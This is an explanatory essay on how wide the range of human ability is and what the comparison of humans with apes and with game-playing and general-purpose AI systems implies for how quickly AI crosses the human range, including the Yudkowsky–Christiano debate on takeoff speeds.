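The psychologist David Wechsler, who later created the most widely used IQ tests, tried to measure the human range directly. For his book *The Range of Human Capacities* (1935), he collected about ninety sets of measurements from groups of roughly 200 to nearly 100,000 people. For each set, he imagined 1,000 people ranked by the measurement, discarded the first and last as possibly abnormal, and divided the highest remaining measurement by the lowest. William Stephenson listed some of the results in his review of the book.

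| Measurement | Ratio of the extremes |
|---|---|
| Body temperature | 1.04 |
| Calcium in the blood | 1.26 |
| Height | 1.28 |
| Neck circumference | 1.53 |
| Pulse rate | 1.86 |
| High jump | 2.02 |
| IQ | 2.30 |
| Body weight | 2.44 |
| Card sorting | 2.50 |
| A difficult learning test | 3.81 |

The ratios are small, but they tend to grow as the ability becomes more complex. Wechsler concluded that people differ less than most of us believe. He thought a genius has only slightly more ability than a merely superior person, but that this slight advantage leads to vast differences in what they produce.

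Some of the ratios depend on a scale with an arbitrary zero. The figure for body temperature must come from an ordinary thermometer scale, because the same spread measured from absolute zero would give a ratio below 1.01. IQ has a similar problem, because in 1935 it usually meant mental age divided by actual age, and nobody has shown that a mental age of ten represents twice the mental ability of a mental age of five.

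Stephenson praised the book but was certain that Wechsler could have found very different figures elsewhere. He cited an intelligence test that University College London gave to some 400 applicants a year. Scores ranged from 50 to 400, a ratio of 8, and he expected the ratio to reach the hundreds in a population wider than university applicants. Examiners could also raise the ratio by adding questions and allowing more time, since the slowest candidates would hardly benefit. In his view, everything depends on what one takes to be "units of amount".

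Memory span has a more natural unit, the number of digits someone can repeat after hearing them once. Most people can repeat only about four or five in reverse order, and people typically differ by only a little. Yet specialists in memory techniques have trained themselves to recall hundreds of digits, and an ordinary computer can store trillions. For memory, Yudkowsky's diagram is about right for untrained people, who score close together and far below what is possible, but training can take a human far above that group.

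### Scientists, stars and programmers

Counts of what people produce give much larger ratios. Shockley (1957), in *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories*, found that some scientists published at least fifty times as fast as others. Shockley later became notorious for promoting eugenics, but other researchers have confirmed that scientific output is very unequal. Zener (1968), in *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity*, describes a typical laboratory from Shockley's data in which a very small fraction of the staff wrote most of the papers. More than a third published nothing in four years, so the ratio of best to worst in that laboratory has no finite value.

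Shockley's explanation makes these figures compatible with Wechsler's. To publish a paper, a scientist has to clear eight hurdles:

- think of a good problem
- work on it effectively
- recognise a worthwhile result
- decide when to stop and write it up
- write adequately
- learn from criticism
- submit the paper to a journal
- persist in making changes

If p₁ is the chance of clearing the first hurdle, p₂ the chance of clearing the second, and so on, then:

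rate of publication ∝ p₁ × p₂ × … × p₈

Someone who is 50% better than a colleague at each of the eight steps will publish about 26 times as much (1.5^8), and an advantage of 63% at each step is enough for a fiftyfold difference. Output can therefore vary far more than any single ability does. But few people are ahead at everything. If the eight abilities were unrelated, only one scientist in 256 would be above the median in all of them.

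The model leaves out other causes of unequal output. Readers of *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, an ecologist's blog post on the model, pointed out that early success brings money and assistants, which lead to further success. They added that scientists rarely work alone, so someone who writes badly can find a co-author who writes well. Two equally able people could therefore have very different publication records.

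*The Best and the Rest* (O'Boyle and Aguinis, 2012) looked for the same pattern on a much larger scale, testing whether performance followed a bell curve or a power law in 198 samples covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. Under a power law, the share of people who produce more than x is proportional to x^(−a), for some fixed positive number a. If a is 2, for example, a quarter as many people produce over 20 articles as produce over 10, and a sixteenth as many produce over 40. A bell curve falls much faster at high values, so almost nobody would produce far more than the average.

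The power law fitted better in all 54 academic fields in the study. On the study's measure of misfit, the power law averaged 23,888 and the bell curve averaged 44 trillion. This is overwhelming evidence against the bell curve but much weaker evidence for a power law, because the test compared only those two shapes. Shockley's data followed a third shape, the lognormal distribution, which results from multiplying many separate factors. The academic samples were also selective, since they included only authors who had published at least one article in one of their field's five leading journals.

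Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014) replied in *On the Distribution of Job Performance* that the extreme skew may come from the measures. They set out seven conditions that a measure must meet before anyone can draw conclusions about how job performance is distributed, including that it should reflect behaviour and combine many behaviours. An article in a leading journal results from years of behaviour, but also from editors' decisions and some luck. O'Boyle and Aguinis had excluded supervisors' ratings in favour of such outcomes because employers often tell raters to follow a bell curve, which guarantees that one appears.

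Programmers are a popular example of unequal ability, and many people in the industry believe that the best are ten times as productive as others. AI Impacts mentions this claim but notes that it is disputed. The claim is also vague, because the comparison could be with the worst colleague or the median one, and productivity could be measured by features finished or by hours spent finding a fault.

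From examples like these, AI Impacts infers that the range between mediocre ability and genius is many times larger than the range below mediocre. This inference depends on measuring the ranges by subtraction. If a mediocre scientist writes one paper and a genius writes ten, the genius is nine papers ahead of the mediocre scientist, who is only one paper ahead of someone who writes none. In ratios, the genius is ahead of the mediocre scientist by a factor of ten, and the mediocre scientist is ahead of the person who writes none by an infinite factor. AI Impacts concedes that it isn't clear how common such large differences are, or how much of them comes from general ability rather than from learning or non-cognitive skills.

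### Training and endowment

Matthew Barnett (2019), in *Two explanations for variation in human abilities*, argues that much of the dispute comes from confusing the ability to learn with competence, meaning what someone can already do. Barnett could not beat Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, even if Carlsen played blindfolded. But Carlsen has spent several hours a day on chess since he was five, and Barnett has spent almost no time on it. A fair test of Carlsen's talent would compare him with someone who had practised as much, and the gap would then be a lot smaller.

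Barnett thinks people's capacity to learn varies relatively little. People read at similar speeds and follow lectures at a similar pace, and those who try to go much faster remember less. He suggests testing this by checking whether people with equal background knowledge and motivation learn new tasks at roughly equal rates, and whether most people could learn everything the best people can if they really tried.

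History gives some support to the second idea. Barnett quotes the educator Sal Khan, who says that about 15% of western Europeans could read four centuries ago. A clergyman of the time might have guessed that 20% or 30% were capable of learning, yet nearly everyone can read today. Experts could be making the same mistake now by underestimating how many people can learn calculus. The Hungarian teacher László Polgár trained his three daughters intensively in chess from early childhood. Two became grandmasters and the third an international master. But the daughters also had the same parents, so we can't tell how much of their success came from training and how much from inherited ability.

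Other evidence suggests that learning ability does vary. The widest ratio in Stephenson's list, 3.81, comes from a learning test. AI Impacts says that some pupils have to work ten times as hard as others to pass the same school courses, although it gives no data. Barnett accepts that some people may never master calculus however hard they try. Like Grace, he attributes this to broken parts. If a different random part broke in each of 100 identical machines, some would stop, some would slow down and some would run as before. He expects that people with no harmful mutations would learn almost equally well, but nobody can test this because no such people exist.

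The distinction matters for comparisons with AI because a machine can be more competent than a person while learning less efficiently. By Barnett's figures, the Go program AlphaGo needed about a hundred million games to reach the level of Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, who had played perhaps 50,000 in his life. AlphaGo was therefore learning about 2,000 times less efficiently per game when it overtook him. This hardly slowed its progress, because a computer can play games much faster than a person. So even if all humans have nearly the same capacity to learn, AI won't necessarily match them all at about the same time. Barnett himself calls the implications for the speed of AI progress "non-obvious".

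### The same two chess players in different units

Chess shows how far the choice of unit can change the answer. Under the Elo formula, the weaker player's expected score is E = 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)), where D is the gap in ratings, and the stronger player expects the rest, 1 − E. Their ratio gives the odds in the stronger player's favour:

(1 − E)/E = 10^(D/400)

Every 400 rating points therefore multiplies the odds by ten. A beginner might be rated 800, and the highest rating any human has reached is Carlsen's 2882. The gap of 2082 rating points is about 5.2 of these tenfold steps, so Carlsen can expect to score about 160,000 points for each point the beginner scores.

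Nobody has had them play that many games, so the estimate comes from a chain of closer contests, in which the beginner loses to club players, who lose to experts, who lose to masters. It could easily be wrong by a large factor, but few people would doubt that the gap in winning odds is huge.

The ratio of the two ratings is meaningless, although at only 3.6 it would fit among Wechsler's ratios. The predictions depend only on differences between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave them unchanged but reduce the ratio to about 2.2.

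Comparing players on single moves is more meaningful. Suppose, hypothetically, that a game lasts 40 moves and one serious mistake loses it. A weak player who avoids serious mistakes on 90% of moves would finish a game without one about 1.5% of the time. A strong player who avoids them on 99.5% of moves would do so about 82% of the time. The probabilities multiply as they do in Shockley's hurdles, so a player who is only 1.1 times as reliable on each move is 55 times as likely to play a game without a serious mistake.

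Whether the human range is "narrow" or "wide" depends on the unit of measurement. The beginner and the champion might score within a factor of two or three of each other on a test of card sorting or memory span, and their brain designs, the starting point of Yudkowsky's argument, are practically identical. Winning odds are the right unit for predicting who will win a tournament. But how soon an AI that plays like the beginner will play like the champion depends on how much work its developers still have to do, which neither the odds nor brain anatomy measures.

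## What comparison with other animals shows

Yudkowsky's line also includes a mouse and a chimpanzee, and the gap between the chimpanzee and the village idiot is the basis of another argument about machines. Human brains are only three or four times as large as chimpanzee brains, and the two lineages split a few million years ago, a short time in evolution. Yet only humans have landed on the Moon. If modest changes to an ape's brain produced such a large gain, modest changes to a mind at human level might produce another.

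The inference needs four premises:

1. The brains of humans and other apes differ only modestly.
2. Humans are enormously more capable than other apes.
3. The difference in brains explains the difference in capability.
4. Comparable improvements exist above the human level.

Some people also conclude that because the gain came suddenly in evolution, it may come suddenly in AI. Yudkowsky defended both conclusions at length in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013).

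### Whether species form a ladder

Living species are the tips of branches on an evolutionary tree, so a line from mouse to chimpanzee to human does not trace a history. The psychologists William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell argued in 1969 against ranking species on a ladder, and Macphail (1987) summarises their case in *The comparative psychology of intelligence*. The idea of a ladder goes back to Aristotle, and Darwin's theory replaced it with a tree. A rat is therefore not a "higher" animal than a goldfish. Experiments on goldfish, turtles, pigeons and rats cannot retrace how intelligence evolved, because none of these animals descends from another.

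Their main target was the psychologist M. E. Bitterman, who had sorted animals by how they learned. In one of his tests, an animal learns which of two options brings food, and then the experimenter repeatedly switches which one does. Rats adapted faster with each switch, but goldfish apparently didn't. Turtles behaved like rats when the options differed in position and like fish when they differed in appearance, and Bitterman took this as a sign of progress up the scale. He later withdrew the claim that goldfish never improve.

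Greenberg still defends a modified version of the ladder, in which evolution produces successive levels of complexity without one species turning into the next. Macphail grants that this is possible if intelligence evolved by the same series of additions in every lineage, but points out that two species could also have reached different abilities by quite different routes.

The critique weakens the inference about machines only somewhat. Chimpanzees are our cousins and have been evolving for as long as we have, so they are only a stand-in for the common ancestor. They are a reasonable stand-in, though, because early members of the human lineage had brains about the size of a chimpanzee's. The critique is a bigger problem for the left-hand end of Yudkowsky's line. If there is no single path from mouse to human, we can't use the distance from mouse to chimpanzee to infer how far intelligence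 usually rises in a given time.

Macphail himself went further, arguing that nobody had demonstrated any difference in intelligence among non-human vertebrates and that psychologists should therefore assume there is none. When a fish fails a test that a monkey passes, the fish may see the objects poorly, have trouble making the required movement, or not want the reward very much. He thought most animal problem-solving comes from forming associations between events, which is useful everywhere because every habitat contains causes and effects. He considered humans the exception and attributed their superiority to an inborn device for acquiring language.

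Other researchers were mostly hostile at the time, but part of the hypothesis has lasted surprisingly well. Colombo, Scarf and Zentall (2021) introduced a collection of papers on it in an editorial also called *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence*. Nearly all the contributors agreed that species do not differ in kind. Pigeons, for example, can learn to tell real words from strings of letters, and crows and fish can discriminate between numbers. Most contributors did think that species differ in degree, such as in how quickly or flexibly they solve problems. Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, argue from work on birds that intelligence varies between species and sometimes involves more than association. Thomas Zentall, in *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, finds the hypothesis less implausible than it looks, but adds that it may be impossible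 to refute, because nobody can be sure that a test suits two species equally well.

If Macphail was right, mice and chimpanzees are equally intelligent, and the only large gap is between humans and other animals. That would make the human case more striking, but it would also leave only one example of such a gap to generalise from.

### General factors in animals

A modest change to a brain could have a large effect if it improved many abilities at once, and this is more plausible if animals have something like general intelligence. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017) reviewed the evidence in *The evolution of general intelligence*. They distinguish a general factor g, which describes differences between individuals of the same species, from a general factor G, which describes differences between species.

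The best evidence for a general factor of intelligence, g, in other animals comes from mice. Researchers commonly test them on five tasks: learning to fear a signal, avoiding an unpleasant stimulus, finding a way through a maze, telling smells apart and swimming to a hidden platform. In one study of 56 mice, g accounted for 38% of the variation in scores, and across studies of rodents the figure is usually between 30% and 40%. Mice with a high g were also better at working out what a new object meant by eliminating the alternatives, and training their working memory raised their g. But in one study of 60 mice, the largest factor accounted for only 19% of the variation, and the researchers concluded that there was no g. There are far fewer studies of primates. In one group of rhesus macaques, a single factor accounted for 48% of the variation across six tasks.

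Newer studies find the same pattern in other animals, with exceptions. According to *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons* (2024), most bird species tested so far resemble mice and humans in this respect, but explaining song sparrows' performance took two factors. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* (2024) found a common factor in dogs, but cautioned that the factor is only a statistical construct until it is validated.

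Critics mostly accept the correlations but dispute what they mean. *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution* (Shuker, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) objects that g is a statistical abstraction, not a trait, so it explains little about how minds work or evolved. *General cognitive performance declines with female age* (2022), a study of wild birds, notes that tests may correlate simply because they all draw on one narrow skill, such as associative learning. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* (2018) raises the possibility that animals solve test batteries by association while people look for rules. If so, similar factors in mice and humans might have different causes.

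The inference about machines depends more on G than on g, because G compares species. A factor found among mice can't be used to rank mice below chimpanzees, just as one found among language models can't be used to place them on a scale with people. In *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*, Arden and Zietsch (2017) include the ranking of species among their concerns about the 2017 review. Peñaherrera-Aguirre (2023) has nonetheless estimated G for extinct primates, including early humans, from skull volume. These estimates assume that brain volume was related to ability in extinct species as it is in living ones, which is part of the dispute.

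### Experiments with apes, monkeys and people

Direct comparisons show that the human advantage depends heavily on the task. In a 2007 study, Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. Some tests concerned the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward, judging quantities and choosing a tool that would work. Others were social, such as copying a solution, following a person's gaze and understanding a pointing gesture.

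On the physical tests, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% right, and the orangutans got 59%. On the social tests, the children got about 74% right and both kinds of ape got about a third right. The researchers concluded that humans have evolved special skills for learning from others, and that these skills appear before children outperform apes more generally. If young children were better at everything, they should have outscored the chimpanzees on the physical tests too.

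All the testers in this comparison were human, so the social tests required the apes to interpret the behavior of another species. The apes ranged from young to adult, while the children had most of their mental development ahead of them. An adult human would have passed nearly all the physical tests. The result is good evidence about which abilities develop first, but it doesn't show that chimpanzees and humans end up with equal physical reasoning.

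An experiment from the 1960s measured how many trials each group needed to learn the oddity problem, in which the subject sees several objects and must pick the one that differs from the rest.

| Group | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| Monkeys | 1,470 |
| Chimpanzees | 1,310 |
| Children aged four to six | 760 |
| Fastest human group | 138 |

Chimpanzees were barely quicker than monkeys. The children needed 710 fewer trials than the monkeys, and the fastest people needed 622 fewer than the children, so the two gaps are about equal in number of trials. In relative terms, the children were about twice as fast as the monkeys, while the fastest people were more than five times as fast as the children. By both measures, the spread among humans is large compared with the distance to other primates, which is the opposite of what Yudkowsky's diagram suggests. But part of that spread comes from age, and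 this is one old experiment. People who have seen odd-one-out puzzles before also have a much easier task, because they only need to recognise the puzzle.

Practice had a similar effect in a well-known test that a chimpanzee seemed to win. Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa (2007) briefly showed numerals on a touchscreen, then covered them with white squares. The subject had to touch the squares in numerical order. When five numerals appeared for about a fifth of a second, a young chimpanzee called Ayumu was right about 80% of the time, roughly twice as often as a group of university students.

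However, Ayumu had practised for a long time and the students had not. In 2009 Alan Silberberg and David Kearns reported that people who practised could match Ayumu's accuracy, and in 2010 Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson reported that two trained students had surpassed it. So the original result is poor evidence that chimpanzees have better memories than people. Still, a chimpanzee can reach the level of a trained person on this task, which makes it less likely that the human brain is superior in every respect.

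### A larger primate brain

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel argues that the human brain is an ordinary primate brain, only bigger. She developed a way to count neurons by dissolving brain tissue into an even suspension and counting the cell nuclei in a sample. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly the number expected for a primate brain of its weight.

Primates pack neurons efficiently. A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons as another is about 35 times heavier, because the cells are larger too, while a primate brain with ten times as many is only about 11 times heavier. A rodent with as many neurons as a person would need a brain of around 35 kilograms. Elephant brains weigh about three times as much as ours, but nearly all their neurons are in the cerebellum, and their cerebral cortex has about 5.6 billion, compared with about 16 billion in humans. This could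 explain why elephants aren't more intelligent than we are. But the long-finned pilot whale, a large dolphin, has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, more than twice the human number, so the number of cortical neurons can't be the whole explanation.

This account gives the inference its most direct support. If about three times as many neurons turned an ape into a human, three times as much hardware might do something similar for a machine at human level, and companies can add hardware far faster than evolution can enlarge a brain. But AI developers have tripled the computing power behind their models many times, and no single tripling has produced a change like the one from chimpanzee to human, which counts against so simple a rule.

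Yudkowsky attributes most of the human advantage to better "algorithms", meaning improvements in how the brain processes information. He argues that natural selection can change an organ's size quickly, so if enlarging an early hominid's brain had been enough, the change would have taken much less time.

He does conclude from the growth of hominid brains that neither more thinking nor larger brains had sharply diminishing returns in the evolution leading to humans. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work for 19%. If further thinking were of little use, natural selection should favour a smaller brain, with the saved energy going elsewhere, such as to the immune system. Hominid brains grew instead, so each improvement in efficiency must have made extra neurons more worthwhile, just as cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on lighting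 in total.

A few million years of hominid evolution required only about a fourfold increase in hardware. The argument therefore also rules out the pessimistic view, held by some people, that every step up in machine intelligence requires an exponential increase in hardware.

Yudkowsky acknowledges that it is less clear how far this extends above humans. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, so there has probably been no strong recent evolutionary pressure for bigger ones. One possible reason is that larger heads make birth more difficult, though some people have unusually large heads and their mothers survive. Another is that extra intelligence stopped helping people have more children. Yudkowsky's example is the mathematician John von Neumann, who had only one child. If so, brains may have stopped growing even though larger ones would have been better at science.

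### A new kind of reasoning

Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli proposed a sharper break between humans and other animals in *Darwin's Mistake* (2008). They argue that many animals notice relations they can perceive, such as one object being bigger than another, but only humans reason about relations between relations. To understand that a kennel is to a dog as a nest is to a bird, a person has to set aside what the four things look like and compare the roles they play.

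Many experiments that seem to show abstract thought in animals may have another explanation. Pigeons and baboons, for instance, can learn to give one response to a screen of sixteen identical pictures and another to a screen of sixteen different ones. They may be reacting to how varied the screen looks rather than grasping "same" and "different". On mixed screens, their responses change gradually with the amount of variety, and they do much worse when there are only a few pictures. The oddity problem has the same ambiguity, because the odd object often stands out.

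Most contributors to the 2021 collection would disagree that the break is so sharp. According to Colombo and colleagues, the psychologist Michael Corballis argued that language combines several abilities, many of which other animals have to some degree. He also argued, in their account, that even the ability to build complex thoughts out of simpler ones is probably not unique to humans. Penn and his co-authors can reply that similar behaviour doesn't prove similar reasoning, which makes the dispute hard to settle by experiment.

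If they are right, the ape-to-human case is an example of a threshold, in which a small change in the brain supplied a missing ability and many others followed from it. This fits the first three premises well but gives little support to the fourth. Learning to read transforms a child's education, but that doesn't show that there is a second skill of the same kind to learn. There might be another ability that we lack and can't easily imagine, as an ape presumably can't imagine algebra. Or human reasoning may already be general enough that no similar step is left.

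### Accumulated culture

Both of these explanations attribute the human advantage to the individual brain. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and the psychologist Michael Tomasello attribute much more of it to what people learn from one another. Tomasello compares culture to a ratchet. People copy a tool or technique accurately enough that improvements survive, and the next generation starts from the improved version. Eventually the group has technology that none of its members could have invented alone.

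In *The Secret of Our Success*, Henrich cites European explorers who were stranded in places where local people lived comfortably. In 1861 members of the Burke and Wills expedition in Australia ate nardoo, a fern that the Yandruwandha people knew how to prepare safely. The explorers skipped some steps and grew weaker however much they ate, and Burke and Wills died. Their brains were no worse than those of the people around them, but they lacked knowledge that had taken generations to collect.

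People with brains much like ours have existed for perhaps 300,000 years, and for most of that time they lived by foraging with simple tools. Farming is about 12,000 years old, and spaceflight is less than a century old. The evolution of the human brain can't by itself explain the Moon landing, because it happened so much earlier.

Burkart and colleagues favour a broad version of this account for animals as well. General learning ability takes a lot of resources and is unreliable, since an inexperienced animal may learn the wrong thing or waste time on something useless. Copying a successful adult reduces that risk. Social learning also requires individual practice, so selection for social learning improves individual learning too. They think general intelligence evolved partly because of culture.

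The cultural account weakens the third premise. Yudkowsky accepts that humans outnumber chimpanzees and communicate far better, so the Moon landing exaggerates the difference between one human brain and one chimpanzee brain. He also accepts that the ability to accumulate knowledge may have been a one-time gain. In an example he considers, going from passing on nothing to passing on 1% of what each individual learns might help a civilisation more than going from 1% to 99%.

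He has two replies. The first is that brains and culture work together. Even if a device could copy skills directly from one chimpanzee to another, he says, chimpanzees would probably never understand linear algebra. Asking how much of human success comes from culture and how much from brains is then like asking how much of a rectangle's area comes from its width. The second is that the gain from sharing knowledge may not be complete. The printing press came long after speech and writing, and the industrial revolution followed it, so better ways of sharing knowledge were still bringing large gains.

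The cultural account has a different implication for machines than the other two. Early humans had to develop the ability to learn from culture when there was little culture to learn from, whereas language models start with a vast written record. The models have therefore already received much of the benefit that culture gave our ancestors, and they can't receive it again.

### Christiano's reply

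The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano answered the argument about speed in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*. He doesn't deny that humans leapt ahead of other apes. His point is that evolution was not trying to produce what humans leapt ahead in. Richard Ngo quotes the central passage in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), and the reasoning runs as follows:

1. Progress tends to be steady in whatever a process selects for, and can be abrupt in anything else.
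2. Chimpanzee evolution selected mainly for surviving and breeding as a chimpanzee, and hardly at all for technology, science or the accumulation of culture.
3. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at these things could therefore go unused for millions of years.
4. When circumstances changed and such abilities began to pay, evolution found the changes quickly.
5. AI developers select for usefulness all the time, so they should find the simple changes early, and usefulness should grow more smoothly.

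Evolution also couldn't plan ahead. Culture is extremely valuable to a group over thousands of years, but selection acts mostly on individuals, who gain little from teaching others. Better cognition doesn't always help an individual reproduce, either. In the study of wild birds mentioned above, *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, birds with better general cognitive performance raised fewer young to the point of leaving the nest.

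Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, offers an analogy in the discussion under *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. If he studied physics for years and then needed abstract algebra for a research problem, he would learn it unusually fast because he already knew so much mathematics. A graph of his algebra knowledge would show a sudden jump, but his progress in physics, the subject he was working on, would be gradual.

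Quintin Pope makes a related objection in a passage that appears in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*. Evolution adjusts the genes that determine how a brain learns, but what each brain learns over its lifetime dies with it. This process is bound to produce a leap once individuals can build on what their predecessors learned. AI training adjusts the learned system itself and doesn't discard the results after every small improvement, so Pope sees no reason to expect the same leap.

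These replies are about the speed of AI progress. They don't reduce the human advantage over other animals or settle how much improvement is possible above us. If anything, Christiano's reply makes it easier to believe that evolution left useful improvements to brains unmade, because he argues that evolution was never selecting for them.

### Answers to the reply

Yudkowsky responded in a 2021 exchange published as the transcript *Yudkowsky and Christiano*. He considers the reply an argument from ignorance because it shows that AI development differs from evolution but not that the difference will make progress smooth. He thinks the human case is evidence about minds in general, whatever process finds them. Evolution added relatively few genes to an ape, and the resulting brain was general enough to build a nuclear power plant, although selection had favoured it for chipping stone tools and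 outwitting other people. He concludes that there must be designs for which a small change brings a very broad gain.

He adds that a technology can have nearly all the right parts and still have almost none of the effect. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of what makes a human brain work, but nowhere near 10% of humanity's effect on the world. Likewise, nobody built a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that had 95% of its ideas and 10% of its transactions.

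One weakness in this answer is that we would see the same evidence even if the crucial step had been extraordinarily lucky, because only a planet where intelligence evolved has anyone to observe it. In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky listed this bias among the problems to solve. The human case proves that a brain like ours is possible, but it is weaker evidence that a search will usually find such steps quickly.

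Yudkowsky concedes that generality should follow a somewhat different curve when people are aiming for it. He pointed to GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, as a system with broad but shallow abilities, unlike any animal at a similar stage. Developments since then fit Christiano's expectation, at least in this respect. Companies use AI systems for a great deal of work even though the best of them still fall short of Epoch AI's standard for staff, whereas chimpanzees can't do office work. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky's claim, which was about a deeper kind of generality that might arrive later.

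Ngo, who examined the dispute in most detail, considers three explanations for why other animals lack advanced culture. The main reason may be that culture is of little use to a species without near-human abilities in other respects (a 40% chance, in his estimate), that evolution did not select for culture directly (45%), or that culture is too complex for such species to acquire (15%). Only the second explanation clearly supports Christiano.

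The first answer has some mathematics behind it. Suppose each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, and the skill disappears at the first failure. The expected number of attempts up to and including that failure is:

1/(1 − p)

At 90% accuracy this is 10, at 95% it is 20, and at 99% it is 100. When accuracy is already high, a small improvement in copying therefore makes skills last much longer, which gives people more time to improve them. If usefulness itself rises this steeply, AI progress could be abrupt even when developers aim for usefulness from the start. One commenter objected that skills differ in difficulty. Animals might learn to pass on fishing well before they could pass on house-building, so the number of skills they share would grow gradually even if each skill had a sharp threshold.

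Ngo also doubts that developers will find every simple improvement early. AI researchers neglected neural networks for years after an influential book, *Perceptrons*, pointed out their limitations. Developers might also train systems on whatever is easiest to measure and get other abilities only as a side effect, as evolution did. Shah replies that researchers may overlook things, but they at least judge AI systems by how useful they are, whereas evolution never selected apes for usefulness.

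Ngo tried to make the disagreement testable by asking whether 100,000 years of moderately strong selection for the beginnings of culture would make an animal such as a chimpanzee much better at it. A hundred thousand years is a small fraction of the time since the human and chimpanzee lineages separated. He gave a 50% probability that simple changes would have this effect, and a 30% probability that people will continually pursue all the simple but powerful changes to AI. He called these numbers very rough, and nobody can run the selection experiment. He found Christiano's argument plausible but far from fully convincing, and moved only slightly towards expecting sudden progress.

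## How long AI takes to cross the human range

Brain anatomy and evolution are indirect evidence about how fast machines will cross the human range. The time machines took to cross it on some tasks is more direct evidence. A crossing time is the time between machines first reaching a lower human level and first reaching a higher one. Measuring it only requires ranking performances, so Lewis's objection to the units of AI scales doesn't apply.

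If Yudkowsky's diagram is right, machines should take a long time to reach the bottom of the human range and then cross it quickly.

### Games and image recognition

AI Impacts collected dates for five tasks in 2020.

| Task | Lower level | Upper level | Years from first attempt to lower level | Years from lower to upper level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the best human, 2006 | About 0 | About 49 |
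| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Best human, 2017 | Under 19 | Over 30 |
| Draughts | Beginner, about 1956 | Close to the best human, 1994 | About 4 | About 38 |
| StarCraft | Beginner, 1998 | Strong professional, 2018 | About 0 | About 21 |
| Labelling ImageNet photographs | Untrained person, 2012 | Trained person, 2015 | Over 14 | 3 |

Only image recognition fits the prediction. In the four games, programs reached beginner level within two decades of the first attempt, and almost immediately in chess and StarCraft. They then took at least another 20 years to reach the upper level.

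The start and end dates for chess are inexact. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) begins the crossing with a program rated about 800. That rating comes from a chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who apparently gave no source, and another unsourced chart shows a machine above 1000 by about 1950. The crossing ends when the program Rybka reached 2902, at which time the highest human rating was Garry Kasparov's 2851. Ending it instead at Deep Blue's 1997 win over Kasparov would shorten the crossing to 40 years, but winning one match doesn't prove that a player is stronger overall.

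Chess programs gained about 2,100 rating points in 49 years, or 43 a year. They then gained about 47 a year, and the best program had reached 3558 by July 2020. Computers and people earn their ratings against different opponents, so the comparison is rough, but programs don't seem to have slowed down or sped up much after they passed the best human.

Early Go programs rarely entered human tournaments, so estimates of their skill are informed guesses. The date when AI passed the top of the human range depends on an inference by Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*. AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in a three-game match in May 2017, and in October a new version beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. The new version would therefore win most games against Ke Jie if the May version could have won more than 11% of its games against him.

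The date when AI surpassed the best human draughts player is also uncertain. The program Chinook took the world title in 1994 because the champion, Marion Tinsley, withdrew with cancer after six drawn games. Chinook never beat him, so AI Impacts describes it as close to the best player and gives 33 years as the shortest crossing time that fits the evidence.

StarCraft is a war game in which both sides act at the same time. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, measures from the game's release, because programmers told him that a simple program could beat a novice from the beginning. He measures to the date when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a professional known as MaNa by five games to none. MaNa seems to have ranked 13th on that year's professional circuit, so the measured period ends before AI had beaten the best human. The two dates also come from different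 games, because AlphaStar played the sequel, StarCraft II.

The ImageNet task is to name what a photograph shows, with five guesses allowed. For AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five people, including the researchers, tried it without a time limit and got between 74% and 89% right, with a median of 81%. The paper sets the top of the human range at an error rate of 5.1%, achieved by the better of two people who had practised. Hardly anyone labels photographs competitively, so a talented specialist might do much better.

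The winning program in 2012 had an error rate of 15.3%, better than the untrained median of 19%, and by 2015 the best program had reached 4.5%. If the lower level were instead the 11% error rate of the best of the five untrained people, the crossing would have taken only one or two years.

### Human tiers on the Epoch scale

Games and photographs are narrow tasks, and general-purpose models may behave differently. *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, by the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, placed groups of people on the scale behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The lab treated each group, which it called a tier, as another model with scores on the same benchmarks.

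| Tier | Capability | Human scores behind it | When leading models pass it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | 2 | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | 4 | February 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | 3 | May 2025 |
| Top performer | 4.53 | 2 | October 2027 (projected) |

The expert is halfway between the average person and the top performer, 1.99 units from each. On a typical benchmark (one with a slope of 1) where experts score 50%, the average person would score about 12% and a top performer about 88%.

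The two halves also take equally long to cross, 29 months each, but this isn't separate evidence that they are equally wide. The lab read the crossing dates from a straight line fitted to the scores of the three leading models at each date, and on a straight line equal distances always take equal times.

There is very little data on human performance, especially at the top, where it comes from only two people. One is the best player of GeoBench, a test of working out where a photograph was taken. The other is a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad who took MATH, a set of competition problems. Both scored 90%. The three expert scores come from two other tests, GPQA Diamond and MMLU, and one of them is only an estimate by MMLU's designers. No expert took the same test as a top performer, so the gap between the two groups depends entirely on how AI models scored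 on all four tests.

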